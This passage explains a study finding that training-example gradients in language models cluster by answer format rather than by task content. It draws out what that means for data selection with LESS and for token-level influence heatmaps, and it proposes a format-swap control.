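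The researchers converted each of five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading, arithmetic, science and computer code, into seven answer formats, giving 35 datasets. Two formats were binary (true/false and yes/no), four were multiple choice with different labels, such as A–D and 1–4, and one was JSON, a structured data format. For 64 examples from each dataset, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer, leaving out the embedding tables so that shared vocabulary could not explain any similarity between gradients.

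They then averaged the cosine between gradients from datasets A and B. Noise in individual gradients lowers this average, so they divided it by √(c_A c_B), where c_A and c_B are the average cosines within each dataset. For example, if the average is 0.25 within each dataset and 0.1 between them, the corrected similarity is 0.4.

Datasets with the same format but different tasks had a corrected similarity of about 0.4. Datasets with the same questions in different kinds of format had a similarity of about zero, the same as unrelated datasets. This pattern held across eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and from early pre-training onwards. Matching answer tokens can't be the whole explanation, because datasets with the same kind of format aligned even when their labels differed.

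Kim and colleagues also examined the training examples that LESS, a data selection method based on gradient similarity, had chosen for three benchmarks. LESS chose examples with letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the available data for a multiple-choice benchmark, and examples with worked reasoning at 2.4 times their share for a benchmark with worked reasoning.

The study did not score tokens, so applying its findings to heatmaps is an inference. Suppose a science question with the answer "B" is influential for a history question with the answer "C". The influence may come from learning to answer with a single letter. A heatmap of the science question could still highlight "photosynthesis", because changing that word alters how well the model predicts "B", and therefore the gradient. A reader would then look for a link between photosynthesis and history that doesn't exist.

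The explanation would be misleading, but the influence could still be real. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on examples in the right format often improves benchmark scores, so editing the highlighted token might change the prediction. Their measurements leave out the inverse Hessian, so they apply most directly to gradient dot products and cosines, and less clearly to full influence functions.

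One way to check for this problem is to rewrite the training question in another format, for example with "true" in place of "B", and recompute the token scores. If "photosynthesis" keeps its score only when the formats match, its influence depends on the format. Matching control tokens for frequency would not reveal this dependence. The edit-and-retrain test could include the same format change as another control, leaving every content word in place.
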